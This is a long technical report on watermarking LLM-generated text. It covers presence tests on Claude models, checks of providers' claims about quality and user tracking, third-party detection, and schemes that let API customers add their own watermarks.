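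A provider could try to hide its watermark by switching between several keys. Gloaguen and colleagues still detected a green list that used three keys at random, because three random pushes rarely cancel exactly. Turning the watermark off for every second reply didn't hide it either. Liu and colleagues paired each key with an inverted key that pushes the other way. With one pair, the fixed-string score fell from 0.42 to 0.05. The random-word score was still 0.34 with one pair, but fell to 0.16 with four. Pairing the keys also made the watermark survive paraphrasing less well.

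### Ten attempts on Claude

All of this evidence for detection comes from watermarks the researchers installed themselves. Claude Fable 5.1, launched in late August 2026, offered a harder test, since Anthropic said it watermarked the model's text but did not disclose the settings. In September, Desyatirikov ran the Red-Green test on it in ten configurations. Some used 6, 12 or 24 digits. Others used groups of digits of different lengths, such as "3 33 333", or nonsense words in case the watermark ignores numbers. Two asked for a paragraph about bicycle gears first, in case Anthropic doesn't watermark short replies. One sent the requests one at a time instead of in a batch.

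None of the ten runs rejected the hypothesis of no watermark. One was uninformative because Fable answered "pears" in 612 of 628 replies. In the other nine, *S* never exceeded 2, whereas it was 9 or 10 for a local model with SynthID-Text at similar sample sizes.

Desyatirikov found one possible reason in how SynthID-Text treats repeated contexts. In the public code, the record of windows already seen is empty when a reply begins. A provider could instead fill it with the windows in the user's prompt to avoid watermarking text that the user pasted in. But the Red-Green prompt contains the digits that the model then copies, so the software would find them in the record and switch the watermark off just before the fruit.

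Desyatirikov tried this on three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model: one unmarked, one with standard SynthID-Text, and one with SynthID-Text and the prompt added to the record. The published test gave *S* = 9 on the standard version and *S* = 1 on the other two, although the version with the altered record was still watermarking its text elsewhere. More samples would not help the test detect that version, because the choice it measures is unmarked. The experiment shows that a provider could make this change and defeat the test, not that Anthropic did so.

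The test can also miss a weak watermark. When Desyatirikov cut SynthID-Text's tournament to a single round, the test detected the watermark in 7% of trials with 100 samples per cell and 13% with 1,000. With two rounds, it detected the watermark in every trial with ten samples per cell. The flagging threshold depends on how much the choice varies between prefixes, and extra samples don't reduce that variation.

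### Two repairs that failed

One fix is to keep the number itself out of the prompt, so that it first appears in the reply. Desyatirikov did this by asking for "the number made of twelve copies of the digit 3". On the local model, a four-copy form of this prompt revealed both versions of the watermark. It also gave a false alarm on the unwatermarked model (*S* = 6, p = 0.0007), because naming a digit made the model choose particular fruits more often.

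Another version of the test asked for two lines in one reply, each with a number and a fruit. It compared the fruits chosen on line two when the number repeated line one's with those chosen when the number was new. A watermark would affect the choice only when the number was new. The test gave the right answer on all three local models. On Claude, it rejected the null hypothesis equally strongly for Fable and for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked.

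The replies showed why. Fable chose bananas on line one 42% of the time when asked to write the same number twice, but 13% when asked for different numbers. Neither model used the same fruit on both lines, so the difference carried over to line two. A clean result on an unmarked Qwen model had not revealed this.

### The redesigned probe

In the final design, Desyatirikov gave Claude a 40-digit number with a space after every digit and asked for a sentence containing the number without those spaces. The nine versions differed only in the last digit. Claude's token counts suggest that it groups digits in threes, so the number and the spaces around it would fill about 16 tokens, enough to cover quite a long watermark window. The fruits were plums, limes, dates and kiwis. Desyatirikov also shuffled cells only within their rows, so that differences in how often the model chose each fruit after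 "I ate" and "I picked" could not distort the p-value.

This time Fable's choices changed with the last digit. It picked kiwis about 70% of the time after a final 1 or 2, but only 19% to 24% after a 3, 5 or 6. To measure the effect, Desyatirikov removed differences between prefixes, averaged the share of each model's favorite fruit for each final digit, and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. This range was 0.57 on Fable, 0.07 on Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 on Claude Sonnet 5, another model not yet marked. The main test gave *S* = 4 and a p-value of 0.0005 on Fable, and *S* = 1 on the other two.

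Desyatirikov had defined a detection in advance. The p-value had to be below 0.01 on Fable and above 0.05 on Haiku, the choices had to vary, and refusals could not cluster in particular contexts. The refusals clustered, so the planned verdict was "inconclusive" despite the low p-value. A safety filter had blocked 44% of the requests to Fable, and the number of refusals in the first round ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the final digit.

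The filter probably didn't create the pattern by removing some fruits more often than others. When the same digits appeared in the prompt without spaces, none of 2,304 requests was refused, which suggests that the filter reacts to the prompt. Such a filter would leave fewer replies in a cell without changing the mix of fruits. The pattern also appeared in cells with few refusals, where the range was 0.55. However, these checks were made after the fact and couldn't change the verdict of the planned analysis.

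The p-value also depended heavily on how the noise level was estimated. Gloaguen and colleagues use the spread within rows in their paper but the spread within columns in their released code. Desyatirikov had chosen the code's method in advance. With the paper's method, the p-value on Fable rises from 0.0005 to 0.055, because *S* counts whole cells and a change of one or two is enough to shift the p-value that much. The range doesn't depend on which method is used.

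A more serious problem is that a shift as large as Fable's can arise without any watermark. The unmarked open model Qwen3-8B had a range of 0.59 with the same kind of 40-digit prompt, slightly more than Fable's. When Desyatirikov drew 50 simulated replies per cell from it, the main test rejected the null hypothesis in all five attempts. Switching on SynthID-Text raised the range to 0.86, so the probe could tell the marked and unmarked versions of Qwen3-8B apart.

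Changing the first 39 digits could distinguish the two explanations. An ordinary bias towards kiwis after a final 1 should persist, whereas a watermark should produce a new pattern. Fable's pattern changed, and the range was still 0.51. But 37% of the requests were refused and the main test did not reject the null hypothesis, so this was only weak evidence of a watermark.

### The repeat in November

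Better evidence came when Anthropic extended its watermark to older models. By November 8, its list included Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. Desyatirikov sent the same prompts to both models again, and also to two newer models. None of the models refused a request. The last column of the table shows how closely each model's pattern across the nine final digits matched Fable's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

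| Model and month | Listed as marked | *S* and p-value | Range | Match with Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | Yes | 4, 0.0005 | 0.57 | – |
| Sonnet 5, September | No | 1, 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5, November | Yes | 4, 0.016 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5, September | No | 1, 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5, November | Yes | 0, 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5, November | Yes | 5, 0.0005 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
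| Haiku 5.5, November | Yes | 0, 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Sonnet 5 is the most informative case. Between September and November, under the same name and with the same prompts, it went from almost no shift to one nearly as large as Fable's, with a similar pattern. A natural preference would have to appear in that period and happen to match Fable's. Selective refusals can't explain the change, because there were none. If Anthropic uses the same key on several models that split digits into the same tokens, their patterns should match. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift too, and the Sonnet comparison supports that conclusion.

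There is still some doubt about the Sonnet 5 result, because Anthropic did not say whether it had changed anything else about how it runs the model, and the p-value of 0.016 did not meet the planned threshold of 0.01. The Haiku 4.5 result is harder to explain, since the model showed almost no shift even after Anthropic listed it as watermarked. Anthropic warns that Haiku 4.5's watermark may be unreliable when sampling settings are changed, but Desyatirikov used the defaults. Haiku also miscopied the number in more than half of its replies, which would weaken a shift but probably wouldn't remove it.

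### A checklist for presence tests

Desyatirikov turned the failures into eight checks to make before believing either result:

1. Run the exact test, at the same sample size, on a model that certainly has a watermark.
2. Run it on unmarked models from the same family as the target. Qwen gave no warning of Claude's habits in the two-line test.
3. Check that the choice varies within each cell. A list can look balanced overall while the model gives nearly the same answer every time after a given prefix.
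4. Find out how the target splits text into tokens, because twelve digits may be twelve tokens or four.
5. State the assumptions about the key, the length of the window and the treatment of the prompt.
6. Look for refusals and malformed replies that cluster in particular contexts.
7. If the test compares two kinds of request, check that the wording doesn't change the model's behavior before the point of measurement.
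8. Look at the whole grid. In one follow-up on Fable, the conspicuous string 111 accounted for most of the effect.

The November results make the second check stricter. Haiku and Sonnet were useful controls for Fable in September, but they could not rule out a preference that only Fable had. Comparing Sonnet 5 with its own earlier replies was much more convincing.

### What a rejection and a null allow a verifier to say

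A null result rules out only the watermarks that the test could have detected. If a run with 12 copied digits on Claude finds nothing, a tester could say only that the model probably has no watermark that reads two to six preceding tokens, uses a stable key, is stronger than a one-round tournament and treats text copied from the prompt as new. The published test missed the watermark on every informative attempt with Fable. Even the redesigned probe met its planned standard for detection on only one of the five models that Anthropic listed as marked, Sonnet 5.5. So if a presence test finds nothing, the agency with the Gemini account still shouldn't tell a client that its text is unmarked.

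A rejection shows that the model's word choice depends on the preceding tokens in a way that is consistent across prefixes. To attribute this to a watermark, a tester needs to compare the model's output with unmarked output from the same model. OpenAI's API allows this for selected models, because customers can switch the watermark on and off. Claude has no such switch. Anthropic also planned to mark all its older models by December 2, 2026, so a new tester probably has no unmarked Claude model to query and would have to rely on replies someone saved earlier.

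### Judging a single text without the key

Even after a conclusive presence test, the newspaper can't tell whether its article came from a marked model and lost its watermark in editing, or came from elsewhere. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test a particular text without the key. The system, TTP-Detect, is for a trusted third party, such as an accredited forensic laboratory. The provider keeps its key and method secret but lets the laboratory generate text with the watermark on or off.

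The laboratory first collects watermarked and unwatermarked continuations of 6,000 short passages and trains a small model to tell them apart. It has to repeat this for each combination of watermark and language model. To test a text, the laboratory sends the first 50 tokens to the provider and gets back 16 watermarked and 16 unwatermarked continuations on roughly the same subject. If the opening doesn't reveal enough about the user's original request, the laboratory can use another model to guess it.

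TTP-Detect then compares the text with both groups in several ways. The trained model turns each text into a list of numbers. The system uses these to check whether the text's nearest neighbors are mostly watermarked and which group it is closer to as a whole. A second small model measures how predictable the words are and how much their predictability varies. A formula fitted to examples combines the results into one score.

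Wang and colleagues tested seven watermarks on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OPT-6.7B, with web text and longer passages. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC for the green list was at least 0.993, and averaged 0.98 after the researchers deleted words, substituted synonyms or paraphrased the text. The AUC for SynthID-Text was between 0.896 and 0.957. Accuracy on SynthID-Text and a similarly subtle scheme was clearly worse without the 32 comparison samples. Longer texts also helped most with the subtle schemes.

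A detector with an AUC above 0.9 can still be too unreliable to justify accusing anyone. On web text from Llama, TTP-Detect caught 86.5% of the SynthID-Text passages and wrongly flagged 7% of the unmarked ones. If 100 of 1,000 submitted texts carry the mark, about 58% of the flagged texts would actually be marked. On the longer passages, the false positive rate was 21.5%, and only about 31% of the flagged texts would be marked. With the same share of marked texts, 90% of those flagged by OpenAI's own detector would be marked, based on its published rates for 200-token texts. A laboratory could set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more marked texts.

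The unmarked texts in these tests came from the same language model with its watermark off. The error rates therefore measure how well TTP-Detect separates marked Llama text from unmarked Llama text. They don't measure how often it would flag text by a human reporter or a different company's model, which a newspaper needs to know.

The laboratory also depends on the provider for its samples. It can't produce unmarked text from current Claude models, so it can't use TTP-Detect on Claude unless Anthropic gives it a switch to turn the watermark off. OpenAI's API switch would provide both marked and unmarked text, but nobody has shown that TTP-Detect works on OpenAI's watermark.

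## Checking a provider's claims about quality, hidden characters and user identity

When Anthropic introduced Claude's watermark in August 2026, it wrote that readers would not notice the watermark, that it had no practical effect on quality, that it added no hidden characters or extra tokens, and that nobody could trace it to a person, organisation or chat. Many customers did not believe this and objected that the watermark would damage code and secretly identify them. Some said anyone could remove it, while others said nobody could. According to Nemecek and colleagues, people cancelled subscriptions in protest, and a GitHub tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

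Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed claims into three classes by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can test some claims with public tools. Testing others requires something only the provider can supply, such as replies from the same model with the watermark on and off. Claims about how the provider manages its keys require an independent auditor, and no accredited body does this work yet. A claim may be easy to test on the published SynthID-Text code but not on Claude. The table applies the three classes to Claude.

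| Claim about Claude's watermark | What would settle it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| It adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Inspecting replies and token counts | Anyone with an account |
| It doesn't affect quality | Replies with the watermark on and off | Outsiders, if Anthropic cooperates |
| Readers can't notice it | A blind comparison of such replies | Outsiders, if Anthropic cooperates |
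| It survives light editing but not a full rewrite | Editing tests with Anthropic's detector | Outsiders, if Anthropic cooperates |
| It doesn't identify the user | An audit of how Anthropic assigns keys | An independent auditor |

### Hidden characters and extra tokens

Some Unicode characters, such as the zero-width space, are invisible on screen, so software could use them to hide a message in a text. Customers had some reason to suspect this after people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025. OpenAI described those characters as a by-product of training.

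A customer can check Claude for hidden characters by taking a reply directly from the API and running a short script that lists the Unicode number of every character. Text copied from a web page or word processor is less suitable because these sometimes insert their own special spaces. Some invisible characters have ordinary uses, such as in certain emoji and in Persian spelling. The script should also look for Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones and for irregular double spaces, since either could carry a message without invisible characters.

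The API also reports how many tokens each reply used. The customer can send the reply back as a prompt and compare the two counts, which should nearly match after allowing for a small fixed overhead. If the model reasons before answering, the customer should switch reasoning off first, because the reply's count includes reasoning tokens.

Nemecek and colleagues report that Anthropic's assurance is correct. They cite a blogger's test of watermark removers and published no check of their own, but anyone with an account can repeat the inspection in a few minutes. If the assurance is correct, a tool that only strips invisible characters does not affect Claude's watermark.

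### Whether the watermark lowers quality

If Anthropic uses a non-distortionary watermark and has implemented it correctly, a single marked reply should on average be as good as an unmarked one, because the watermark only replaces the source of the randomness used to choose words. The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in Keyvan's *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (2026), called it unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice "an iota of clarity" to embed clues about a text's origin. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* accuses AI companies of treating words as interchangeable. "Gray" and "overcast" do mean different things, but an unmarked model also chooses between them at random.

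The guarantee doesn't cover a set of replies, because the key stays the same and makes replies to the same prompt more alike. If a customer asked for the earlier sentence about cold weather 20 times, and the same four tokens came before the word each time, they would get "gray" 16 or 17 times instead of 10. Someone who wants 20 different slogans is therefore more likely to notice the watermark than someone who reads one reply.

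In the largest quality test, Google served watermarked text to some Gemini users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked text. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. But Google ran the test itself and published only aggregate results, and ratings of single replies would probably miss a loss of variety across replies. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures.

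Independent evidence on whether watermarks lower text quality is mixed. *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation Due to LLM Watermarking* (2024) used a language model as a judge and found that the watermarks of the time reduced the coherence and depth of answers. It also found that simple classifiers could tell watermarked from unwatermarked text moderately well. *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* describes a quiz in which readers could not pick out the watermarked answers, but its author admits that the quiz was not a scientific study.

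### An experiment with the open code

Nemecek and colleagues also tested quality in the same experiment that measured detection rates on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using SynthID-Text's non-distortionary configuration. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated a watermarked reply, an unmarked reply from the same random seed, and an unmarked reply from a different seed as a control. If the watermark changes a reply no more than a new seed does, its effect is no larger than ordinary chance variation. They did the same for 364 programming problems, generating ten programs per problem in each condition.

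The researchers decided in advance how large a difference could be and still count as equivalence. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another model, could change by no more than 5%. When a language model compared pairs of replies without labels showing which was watermarked, the watermarked ones had to win between 45% and 55% of the time. The share of programs that passed their tests could change by no more than five percentage points.

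| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Win rate of watermarked replies | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Watermarked programs that passed | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

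The prose results met every limit on both models. On Llama, a new seed changed perplexity more than the watermark did. The judge rated most pairs as ties, which is consistent with little difference between them, but human readers might be more sensitive to style.

The code result on Llama is less reassuring because the pass rate was 3.1 percentage points lower for watermarked programs. The confidence interval excluded zero and extended slightly beyond the five-point limit. In theory, a non-distortionary watermark should not reduce correctness when averaged over many keys. The drop may have occurred because a single key consistently biased the model toward a few poor choices in common stretches of code. Repeating the test with several keys would show whether the drop persists.

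The detection rates in the table are for a false positive rate of 1%. The detector's AUC on prose was 0.78 for Gemma and 0.82 for Llama, but on code it was 0.55 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, and fewer than 1% of Gemma programs reached 200 tokens. In this experiment, poor detection on code was a larger problem than broken programs, which customers had feared.

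### Why results from open models do not settle the question for Claude

Anthropic has not disclosed how many tournament rounds Claude's watermark uses or whether it has an entropy cutoff, and both could affect quality and detection. Anthropic says the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is required. This could mean that there is a deliberate cutoff, or only that a tournament has no effect when the candidates are identical.

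The way a provider speeds up its model can also affect whether a watermark is detected. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, replacing the first one it rejects. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects SynthID-Text in *TextSeal2*, using the open model Qwen3.5-9B. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found the watermark in 89% of 200-token answers with ordinary decoding but only 50% with speculative decoding. In their setup, a separate key governed the last token of each round of drafting, which weakened the signal. The researchers work at Meta and were promoting a rival watermark, but that matters less here because they compared SynthID-Text with itself.

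At the same length, Nemecek and colleagues detected only 39% with a threshold that allowed ten times as many false positives. The two experiments used different models, prompts and settings. Detection rates for this one published method vary so widely that it is unsafe to assume any particular rate for Claude.

### What OpenAI's switch changes

Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September that nobody outside a provider could compare a deployed model's output with its watermark on and off. OpenAI's API switch made this possible in October for selected models. Customers can now test the quality claim on the deployed system with their own prompts, which is better than relying on examples the provider has chosen. By early December, nobody outside OpenAI appeared to have published such a comparison. Sander and colleagues tested OpenAI's textGrain, but on open models and with their own implementation.

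Following the design of Nemecek and colleagues, a customer could generate one set of replies with the watermark and two without, send the requests in mixed order so that changes in the service affect all three sets equally, and have people or a model judge the replies blind. The customer could then train a classifier like those in the 2024 study to distinguish marked from unmarked replies, and test it on replies not used in training. If it did no better than chance, it found no consistent difference.

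Detecting a small effect requires many replies. If 62% of unmarked programs pass their tests, a customer needs about 4,200 programs in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point drop takes about 37,000. Using the same problems in every set should reduce these numbers. A test on 50 prompts could expose a serious fault but could not show that the watermark has no effect on code.

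Variety is worth testing separately, because textGrain is designed to give up some of it to make the text easier to detect. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes an adjustable "entropy budget", which limits how much of the model's choice the watermark key may control. With a budget of zero, the text is unmarked. If the budget is 20% and the model is choosing between two equally likely words, the key leaves about 0.8 bits of entropy instead of 1, which changes the odds from even to roughly 76 to 24. About 15 out of 20 replies to the same prompt would then contain the favored word.

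A customer could send many prompts repeatedly with the switch on and off and measure the entropy of the first word of the reply. If the entropy falls by a fifth on average, the budget is probably about 20%. This assumes that the deployed version works as described and that the switch changes nothing else. The result would apply only to that model in the API, since OpenAI could use a different budget for ChatGPT in the EU.

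Customers can also use the switch to test speed. Sander and colleagues found that textGrain added 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their implementation, and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a minimal version. Across the two versions, a 500-token reply would take 0.1 to 1.5 seconds longer. OpenAI's own software may be faster.

Claude has no switch to turn off the watermark, and the closest substitute is unreliable. On the six older models for which Anthropic warns that marking is unreliable at changed settings, a customer could set the temperature very slightly below the default, which by itself would barely alter the text, and compare the replies with those at the default. But some or all of those replies might still be watermarked, and only someone with access to the detector could check.

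### Whether the watermark can identify a user

The published SynthID-Text method puts no message about the user in the text. But a provider could give each customer a different key, then trace a text by running the detector with each key to see which one matched. The text would contain no name or account number, and each customer's replies would look like ordinary watermarked text.

Giving each customer a separate watermark key would be practical even with many customers. A provider with a million customers that wants at most a 1% chance of any wrong key matching would need a false positive rate of one in 100 million per key. If the watermark is as strong as OpenAI's published detection rates imply, the same rough calculation as for short texts gives a required length of about 830 tokens to find the right customer 80% of the time. That is some 620 words, which is usually shorter than a feature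 article.

Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key would let anyone recover information about the user. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test can distinguish a shared key from separate ones, so neither Anthropic nor its accusers can prove their claims.

Two customers could partly check whether a provider uses watermark keys to identify users by running the same watermark test from separate accounts and comparing the patterns. If the same model's word choices shifted one way for the first customer and another way for the second, the accounts would likely have separate keys. Matching patterns would suggest that they share a key. But a provider could reserve special keys for a few accounts it wanted to trace, or add a second, weaker pattern that the test would miss. Confirming that the provider isn't tracing any users therefore still requires an auditor who can see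 how many keys exist, who receives them and how often they change.

An audit of the keys would not make customers anonymous either, because a provider that keeps its logs could search them for the text and find the account.

### Whether editing removes the watermark

According to Nemecek and colleagues, research on open models contradicts both the customers who thought anyone could remove the watermark and those who thought nobody could. These watermarks usually survive light edits, but paraphrasing weakens them considerably and translation removes them. Whether a watermark is detected also depends on the text's length and the detector's threshold, which neither group specified.

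Researchers admitted to Anthropic's private preview can now test this on Claude. They could edit a few hundred marked texts to different degrees, submit each version and record how many the detector still flags. They could also measure how often it flags human writing that Claude has only proofread. The detector's yes-or-no result is enough for both tests, although a numerical score would give more information per text.

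### What providers could disclose, and why they hold back

Nemecek and colleagues ask for five things:

1. Providers should release matched outputs with the watermark on and off, and a detector that reports its score and the thresholds for a verdict.
2. They should disclose which version of the watermark they run, how strong it is, and whether they turn it off at low entropy. If they do, they should publish the cutoff and the share of each type of content it affects.
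3. Accredited auditors should inspect how providers manage their keys. Detectors should have published error rates, and people should be able to dispute a result without relying solely on the provider.
4. Everyone should use the same test protocol, with results broken down by language and type of content.
5. Each provider's detector should accept texts and return scores in the same way, so that a verifier can check several providers without their sharing keys.

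A provider could meet the first two requests on its own. OpenAI's switch already provides the matched outputs for some of its models, but not the detector's scores. Rijo reports that OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outsiders study the method, though they would still need to know the settings OpenAI uses in its products.

Providers have the strongest reasons for caution with the detector. A person who can query one freely can edit a text until the verdict changes, and a numerical score makes this easier by showing whether each edit helped. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking tools, says strict rate limits protect against misuse. It tells users not to use repeated queries to reverse-engineer or remove a watermark, and not to infer an account from a result.

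OpenAI had broader doubts in 2024, when it built a text watermark but did not release it. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* quotes the company saying that rewording with another model could defeat the watermark, and that it might "disproportionately impact some groups". One concern was the effect on people who rely on AI to write in a second language. Another was that even a low false positive rate produces many wrong accusations when people check many texts. In October 2026, OpenAI still described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

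These concerns are a better reason to limit access to the detector than to keep the settings secret. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a watermark's strength and entropy cutoff reveal nothing about the key, and that paraphrasing can remove the watermark without knowledge of either setting. Disclosing how many preceding tokens set the seed would be riskier, because it would save a forger some of the work of learning the pattern. Nemecek and colleagues suggest giving detector scores only to accredited organisations, which would allow independent testing without giving everyone a tool for removing the watermark.

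## Adding your own watermark to text from an API

An API customer can't use a provider's watermark to recognise its own text, because other customers' text carries the same mark and the provider decides who may check it. The content agency might want a mark that only it can read, to find copies of its articles on other sites or settle a dispute with the newspaper over whether it supplied a particular piece. It can't control how a hosted model picks each token, but it can add a mark by choosing between several versions of a text, editing the finished text, or rewriting it with a second model that it runs itself.

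### Choosing among candidates

Dara Bahri and John Wieting of Google DeepMind designed the scheme in *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* for customers who can only send prompts and read replies. The customer builds the text in chunks of at most *k* tokens and takes five steps for each chunk:

1. Send the prompt and the text so far to the API, and ask for *m* possible continuations.
2. Merge identical continuations and note how often each one came up.
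3. Cut each continuation into overlapping runs of four tokens. Hash each run together with the secret key, which gives a fixed but random-looking number between 0 and 1. If a run appears in several continuations, count it in only one of them, picked at random.
4. Add up each continuation's numbers and convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of random sums that would be lower.
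5. Adjust the scores for repeats, add the continuation with the highest adjusted score to the text, and start again.

The adjustment raises each score to the power *m*/*c*, where *c* is the number of times the continuation came up. Averaged over keys, a continuation that came up three times out of four is then chosen 75% of the time. The customer can test a text later without the model or the prompt, by hashing every distinct run of four tokens with the key and adding up the resulting numbers, which average 0.5 in unmarked text.

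Bahri and Wieting prove that the watermarked text has exactly the same distribution as the model's ordinary output, provided that the numbers for different runs of text are independent. Reusing one key weakens this independence and, as with Claude's watermark, makes replies to the same prompt more alike. Shorter runs make both problems worse because they recur more often, but they also survive editing better.

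An idealised case shows how strong the mark can be. Suppose the customer asks for four continuations per chunk and all four are different, so that their scores are four independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The highest of four such numbers averages 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an unmarked chunk. A single score has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the mean of 20 chunks has one of 0.29/√20, or 0.065, and

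z = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.065 ≈ 4.6.

Fewer than one unmarked text in 400,000 would score that high. With 50-token chunks, the customer pays for 4,000 generated tokens to get a 1,000-token article, and also for sending the growing text back to the API for each new chunk.

The real detector doesn't know where the chunks begin, so it pools the numbers for all the runs. In the ideal case, this gives nearly the same z-score. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would find the mark in almost every 1,000-token text, but in only about 80% of 400-token texts and 35% of 200-token texts.

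Working in chunks is essential. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, show that when a customer picks one of *N* complete outputs, the detection rate can't exceed *N* times the false positive rate. Each candidate is an ordinary output, which the detector flags at the false positive rate, so the chance that it would flag any of the *N* is at most *N* times that rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, choosing among four whole articles limits the detection rate to 4%. Twenty chunks with four candidates each allow about a trillion different articles, so the limit no longer restricts the detection rate.

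If an API can't continue an unfinished reply, a customer may have to add the watermark by choosing among whole replies, and would then need to test several texts together to detect it. Yossef and colleagues did this with images from OpenAI's API, choosing each image from eight candidates. The detection AUC was 0.815 for single images and 0.978 for batches of five. An agency could test short product descriptions together in the same way if it knew they all came from one source.

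Bahri and Wieting measured watermark detection on the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 5,233 prompts and texts cut to between 25 and 250 tokens. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the paraphrasing.

| Chunk length and candidates | AUC, unedited | AUC, 10% of tokens replaced | AUC, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 4 candidates | 0.829 | 0.719 | 0.494 |
| 50 tokens, 32 candidates | 0.942 | 0.855 | 0.511 |
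| 10 tokens, 4 candidates | 0.938 | 0.857 | 0.513 |
| 10 tokens, 32 candidates | 0.982 | 0.940 | 0.550 |

The scheme would work less well in practice than these AUCs suggest. At thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%, the results for 50-token chunks imply an average detection rate of only about 7% with four candidates and 43% with 32. Many of the texts were short, and even the longest had only five chunks. Paraphrasing removed the mark almost completely at every setting.

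Cutting the chunks from 50 tokens to 10 helps about as much as going from 4 candidates to 32, without generating any more tokens. But it takes five times as many rounds of requests and may reduce quality somewhat. With 4 candidates, perplexity was 4.06 for 10-token chunks and 3.76 for 50-token chunks, compared with 3.50 for ordinary sampling.

### When the candidates are nearly identical

If all four candidates are the same, the customer has nothing to choose from and the chunk carries no mark. If they are two different texts, each generated twice, the winner's mean score falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and z over 20 chunks falls from 4.6 to 2.6. Partial overlap also weakens the mark. If the candidates differ in only 10 of their 50 runs, the other 40 end up in the article whichever candidate wins. Those 40 add chance variation but no signal, so z can't exceed about 2.1.

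The scheme is therefore weak on code and fixed facts, as providers' watermarks are. Bahri and Wieting suggest getting candidates more cheaply by buying one reply and having a small model paraphrase it several times, but they warn that the paraphrases may share many runs of words. Scoring meaning instead of wording would help the watermark survive a paraphrase, but candidates that answer the same prompt often mean the same thing, which again leaves few distinct options to choose from.

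### SAEMark

In *SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the customer chooses among candidate sentences instead of fixed-length chunks. The key determines a target value for each sentence, and the customer samples up to 50 candidates and keeps the one whose score is closest to the target. The score comes from a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as one for Python function definitions. The score measures how far a few prominent features dominate the sentence. The customer runs this tool on a separate model, so they need only API access to the model that writes the text.

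With 50 candidates and a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate was 99.8% on English web text and 99.6% on Chinese summaries, but 73.9% on replies to instructions and 50.2% on Python programs. On the English text, the rate fell to 96.8% with ten candidates and 77.4% with five. Marked replies from three models scored within 0.2 points of unmarked ones on a five-point scale. Generating the candidates in parallel saves time, but an API customer still pays for all of them.

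The mark can also carry a short message. Yu and colleagues recovered ten bits with more than 90% accuracy, enough to tell 1,024 clients apart. The mark survived word deletions and synonym substitutions fairly well, but the editing tests changed only words. Deleting a whole sentence could do more harm, because every later sentence would then be matched to the wrong target.

### Editing the finished text

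Older methods mark a text after the model has finished it. *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that hashes each word with the word before it to get a random bit. The software then tries to replace each word that has the bit 0 with a synonym that has the bit 1, leaving pronouns, prepositions and names alone. The detector counts the words with the bit 1, which make up about half of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

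In one example, a 93-word passage about flocking birds, the software replaced 11 words. The p-value fell from 0.96 to 0.00004 under the more careful of two detectors, which counts only words that have good synonyms. Changing "type" to "kind" and "group" to "team" does little harm, but the birds now "locate nutrition" and flocking "is believe to have evolved" to help animals survive. A better synonym model would avoid the grammatical error, but it would still have to change words that the writer or the language model chose for a reason.

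The mark survives some editing. When Yang and colleagues translated half of a text's sentences into another language and back, detection remained fairly good, but the mark almost disappeared when they swapped half the words for synonyms. A full paraphrase is just as damaging. In *POSTMARK*, Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024) tested the method on text from five models. On four of them, including GPT-4, the detection rate fell from between 81% and 99% to at most 3% after GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the text. On the fifth, the small open model OPT-1.3B, it was about 1% even before paraphrasing.

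Chang and colleagues designed PostMark to survive paraphrasing by tying the mark to the text's meaning:

1. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A secret table pairs each word in a large vocabulary with the embedding of a random document. The pairing is the key.
3. The software finds the words whose table entries are closest to the text's embedding and keeps the ones that suit the topic. By default, it selects 12 words for every 100 in the text.
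4. GPT-4o rewrites the text to include those words.

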